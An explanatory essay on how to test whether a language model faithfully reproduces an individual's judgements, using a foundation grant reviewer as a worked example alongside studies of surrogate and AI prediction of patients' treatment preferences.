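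Suppose a foundation's reviewer has rejected every application that depends on an untried instrument. She may dislike risking the foundation's money, or she may think a failed instrument can ruin a young scientist's career. If every such application was expensive and came from a young scientist, her verdicts fit both explanations.

Whether this matters depends on what the foundation wants to match. The two explanations lead to different verdicts when an established scientist proposes a cheap untried instrument, so a model that had the wrong one would get that verdict wrong. If they led to the same verdict on every application she could receive, the model would lose no behavioural fidelity. Her values matter because they affect a verdict she hasn't yet given, and asking her to judge such an application would help to show which explanation is right. Knowing her values could help the foundation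 to think of that application, although Yuan offers no standard procedure for extracting them from interviews or records.

The foundation may also want the model to write her reports. A faithful model would then have to match her reasons as well as her verdict, because two reviewers who reject the same application for different reasons give the applicant different advice about what to change.

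## How to build a test that surface imitation fails

A model that has learned only the reviewer's manner can write a convincing report, and one that has learned only what most reviewers think can agree with her on most applications. To build a test on which both would do badly, the foundation can record her verdicts before she sees the model's, then concentrate on the applications where simple guesses about her verdicts are wrong.

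### Verdicts recorded in advance

The foundation should finish the model and its instructions, then stop changing them. The reviewer judges applications that arrive afterwards, and a colleague locks her verdicts away before the model judges the same applications. If she is leaving too soon for that, the foundation could build the model from her first 26 years of verdicts and test it on the last four, which at 100 applications a year would give 400 cases. A random sample from all 30 years would be worse, because it might include revised versions of applications that went into the model.

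An experiment on end-of-life care shows why she has to give her verdict before seeing the model's. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a GPT-4o-based agent to decide for them whether to accept resuscitation in five scenarios. Participants made their own choice before seeing the agent's choice and its reasons. They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (the 86.7% reported in the abstract), but in nine of those cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the agent's reasoning.

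The participants' first choices matched the agent's in only 56 cases, or 75%. Predicting the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53, although that count is slightly inflated because it includes each person's own choice. So there is little sign that the agent had learned how the participants differed. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a similar system under development in Singapore, quotes the 86.7% without mentioning the nine cases.

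Some weeks later, the reviewer should judge some of the applications again, mixed in with new ones and without access to her old reports. This measures her retest agreement, or how closely her new verdicts match her old ones. She should not see any of the model's verdicts until she has finished.

### Rivals for the model

The test should compare the model with three generic baselines: the reviewer's most common verdict, the same language model without her data, and the same language model given its own description of a typical senior chemistry reviewer, as in Kassis's from-memory control.

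Another useful comparison is a simple statistical model fitted to her past verdicts. Unlike a generic baseline, it uses her data, so it shows whether the language model is making good use of the same information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test in which language models received 20 examples of each participant's choices about who should get a kidney. The examples hardly helped them predict that person's other choices. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another.

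The foundation should also check whether the model's verdicts are closer to the reviewer's own or to those typical of people like her. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, made this comparison for 14,000 participants in a European survey. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a profile of each person and asked the models to answer 15 attitude questions as that person would. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's own answer.

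The typical answers correlated at 0.44 with people's own, so they predicted individuals better than either language model did. However, researchers need other people's answers to work out the typical ones. The models had only the profiles, so they couldn't have known how a person differed from others with the same profile. A model of the reviewer has her reports and past verdicts, so if it shows the same pattern, it has made little use of them.

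The swap test has the same weakness here as in chess, where players tended to reach different positions. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that another person's history differs in subject matter as well as in preferences. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reduces this problem by replacing a user's records with another user's records of similar content. If two of its reviewers had judged the same applications, the foundation could do better by building both models from those files, so that only the reviewers' verdicts and reports differed.

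### A worked example with 400 applications

Suppose the generic baseline matches the reviewer on 328 of the 400 applications and the model matches her on 344.

| | Model matches her | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline matches her | 310 | 18 | 328 |
| Baseline does not | 34 | 38 | 72 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

The model agrees with her on 86% of applications, and the baseline on 82%. The discriminating cases are the 72 applications where the baseline disagrees with her, and the model matches her verdict on only 34 of them, or 47%.

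The foundation can use McNemar's test to check whether the model's lead over the baseline could be luck. The test ignores the 348 applications on which both were right or both were wrong, because those cannot favour either. That leaves 34 gains, where only the model was right, and 18 losses, where only the baseline was. If the two were equally good, gains and losses would be equally likely, with about 26 of each. The test statistic is

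χ² = (gains − losses)² ÷ (gains + losses) = (34 − 18)² ÷ (34 + 18) = 256 ÷ 52 ≈ 4.9

This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A common correction for small samples lowers the statistic to 4.3, which is still significant. Treating 86% and 82% as results from two separate sets of 400 applications would not have shown a significant difference, because it ignores that the model and the baseline judged the same applications. With 100 applications and the same proportions, the statistic would be only about 1.2.

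The 47% can also mislead if the foundation reports it alone. There are only two possible verdicts, so the model matches the reviewer on a discriminating case whenever it contradicts the baseline. A program that always contradicted the baseline would score 100% on the 72 discriminating cases and 0% on the other 328. So the foundation should also report how often the model contradicted the baseline when the reviewer didn't. This happened on 18 of the 328 applications, or 5%.

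After she retires, nobody will know which new applications are discriminating cases, but anyone can see when the model and the baseline disagree. In the example, they disagreed 52 times, and the model was right in 34 of those cases. When the model recommends something unusual, the foundation could therefore expect it to be right about 65% of the time.

### Departures that were only slips

Some of the reviewer's 72 departures from the baseline will be slips she wouldn't repeat. Suppose her settled verdict agrees with the baseline on 342 of the 400 applications, and she has a 5% chance of giving the opposite of her settled verdict on any application. She would then depart from the baseline by mistake on about 17 of the 342, and on purpose on about 55 of the remaining 58. A 5% slip rate would therefore make nearly a quarter of the discriminating cases slips.

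This happens because the cases where she departed from the usual verdict also include most of her mistakes. A model that gave her settled verdict on every application would match only 55 of the 72, or 76%. The comparison is also unfair to the baseline, which scores zero because the foundation chose the cases it got wrong.

The remedy is to choose the cases by the reviewer's first verdict and score them against a second, independent one, given only after she has had time to forget the first. She judges all 72 again, together with 82 of the other 328 so that she can't guess why she is seeing them. Suppose the results for the 72 are as follows.

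| Model's verdict | Cases | She repeats her first verdict | She switches to the baseline's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as her first verdict | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| Same as the baseline's | 38 | 21 | 17 |

The model matches her second verdict on 32 + 17 = 49 of the 72 cases, or 68%, and the baseline matches it on 19, or 26%. The expected score for a model that always gives her settled verdict is 95%. So the model is better than the 47% suggested, because many of its apparent failures were her slips. But it still missed 21 of the 53 departures she made twice, and the foundation should read those applications closely to see what it overlooked.

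The repeated verdicts also give her retest agreement. If she repeats 77 of the 82 verdicts sampled from the other 328 cases, scaling up suggests she would repeat about 308 of the 328. Adding the 53 she repeated from the discriminating cases gives 361 out of 400, or 90%. The model has therefore closed about half of the gap between the baseline's 82% and her retest agreement.

### Scoring the verdict and not the prose

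The model's score should not depend on how much its reports resemble hers. *Back in Style* (2026) notes that researchers who simulate users still mostly measure fidelity by having another language model judge whether the simulated user fits its description. That judge may be responding to tone. In the evaluation for *Less Is Personal*, human judges answered separate questions about whether an output did the task correctly and whether it matched the user's style.

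The foundation's simplest option is to reduce the model's report and the reviewer's to "fund" or "reject" before anyone compares them. If the model also has to match her reasons, the reviewer and the model could each mark the decisive fault on a fixed list, so a colleague could compare their reasons without seeing their wording.

### Pairs that differ in one cue

Even a good score on discriminating cases doesn't show which facts the model is using. The foundation can test this by changing one cue in a real application, for example by replacing a proven instrument with an untried one. The reviewer judges one version now and the other some weeks later among unrelated applications, with the original first in half of the pairs. The model also judges both versions. If it has learned how she treats untried instruments, its verdict should change in the pairs where hers does and stay the same in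 the others.

On retest, she gives a different verdict on about 10% of identical applications, so about four changes in 40 pairs can be expected by chance. If her verdict changes in 14 pairs and the model's in five, the model probably gives the cue too little weight. Most changes will occur in borderline applications, because adding or removing a single fault won't change the verdict on an excellent or hopeless project. Asking for a rating from 0 to 10 as well as a verdict would reveal smaller effects.

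An experiment with a similar design shows why the foundation should look at the verdict and not the explanation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models on patient descriptions with one added statement of the patient's preferences, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The models always acknowledged the preference, but their recommendations shifted only modestly. Similarly, a model of the reviewer might mention the untried instrument in every report, because she always does, and then recommend funding anyway.

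Some pairs should differ only in something she ignores, such as how elegantly the applicant writes. A model whose verdict changes between the two applications in such a pair is relying on a cue she doesn't use. Somebody also has to check that each altered application still makes sense, since a new instrument may need a different budget and timetable.

### How well do people predict each other?

The model's 47% on discriminating cases would look better if colleagues who had worked with the reviewer for years scored only 30%. The foundation should ask some of them to predict her verdicts on the same applications. Medical researchers have run this kind of comparison many times, because most American states tell doctors to consult a relative or other surrogate when a patient can't decide. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

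*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and two colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Results on discussion differ between individual studies. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, included in the later review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

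Knowing a patient personally may add little to a sensible guess about what treatment they would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. On the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than those in the full review. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, found that surrogates chosen by 401 older patients predicted the patients' choices no better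 than the most common answer did.

A study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gives enough detail to pick out the cases where the usual answer was wrong. Surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug and were right 96% of the time. But 195 wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused it.

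*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested software on the same task, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation. The researchers built one model from demographic data, another from information likely to be in medical records and a third from richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. That figure should be compared with the share of participants who gave the more common answer. If 65% wanted resuscitation, for instance, a program that always predicted "yes" would be nearly as accurate.

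Language models have reached similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 how each of 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, had made 28 treatment choices. GPT-4 then predicted 20 further choices between two treatments with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Cheng and colleagues call this comparable to human surrogates, but the surrogates answered different questions. The surrogates' accuracy went from 68% to 78% when the scenarios changed, so a fair comparison needs the same patients and the same choices.

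The most ambitious proposal is the personalised patient preference predictor, a language model trained on a patient's own writings and records. Its proposers had not finished and formally tested a prototype when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a study in which a model given interviews reached an accuracy of about 85%. That appears to be the normalised figure from Park and colleagues' simulations of Americans, not the raw accuracy.

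Earp and colleagues have a better plan for testing a predictor. They would give a set of scenarios to people who can still decide, and compare those people's choices with predictions by both the software and human surrogates. Where possible, they would also study people close to losing the ability to decide. The software would use only data from before the loss, and the researchers would check its predictions against what those people said shortly beforehand and, if they recovered, afterwards. Earp and colleagues accept that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before the illness.

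### Changes of mind, rare cases and deference

A model that accurately reproduces the reviewer's judgement from last year may be poor at reproducing her judgement now. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked patients about their wishes more than once. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their answers, often as their health, mood or understanding of their illness changed.

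Some of those changes may have been wavering. A patient who always leaned the same way, but gave the opposite answer at random 10% of the time, would have an 18% chance of seeming to change over two interviews and a 41% chance over five. This may help explain why Murali and colleagues found more change in studies that asked more often. Repeated questions can separate wavering from a real change of mind, since somebody who is wavering tends to go back to their usual answer. But no test can settle whether the foundation should want the reviewer's old view or her new one. Once she has retired and stopped reading applications, she may have no new view for the model to match.

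Rare cases remain a problem even with 400 applications. If eight are of an unusual type and the model gets all eight right, its true error rate on that type could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Making one-cue pairs from those eight would supply a few more examples.

Recording the reviewer's verdict first prevents the model from changing her mind about that application. It doesn't help if months of reading the model's reports have already changed how she judges, a risk like the one Turchin saw in sideloads. A retest wouldn't reveal this change, because she would still seem consistent. The foundation could check for it by having her rejudge some applications she assessed before she started using the model. If her new verdicts had moved away from her old ones and towards the model's, some of their agreement would come from the model's influence on her.
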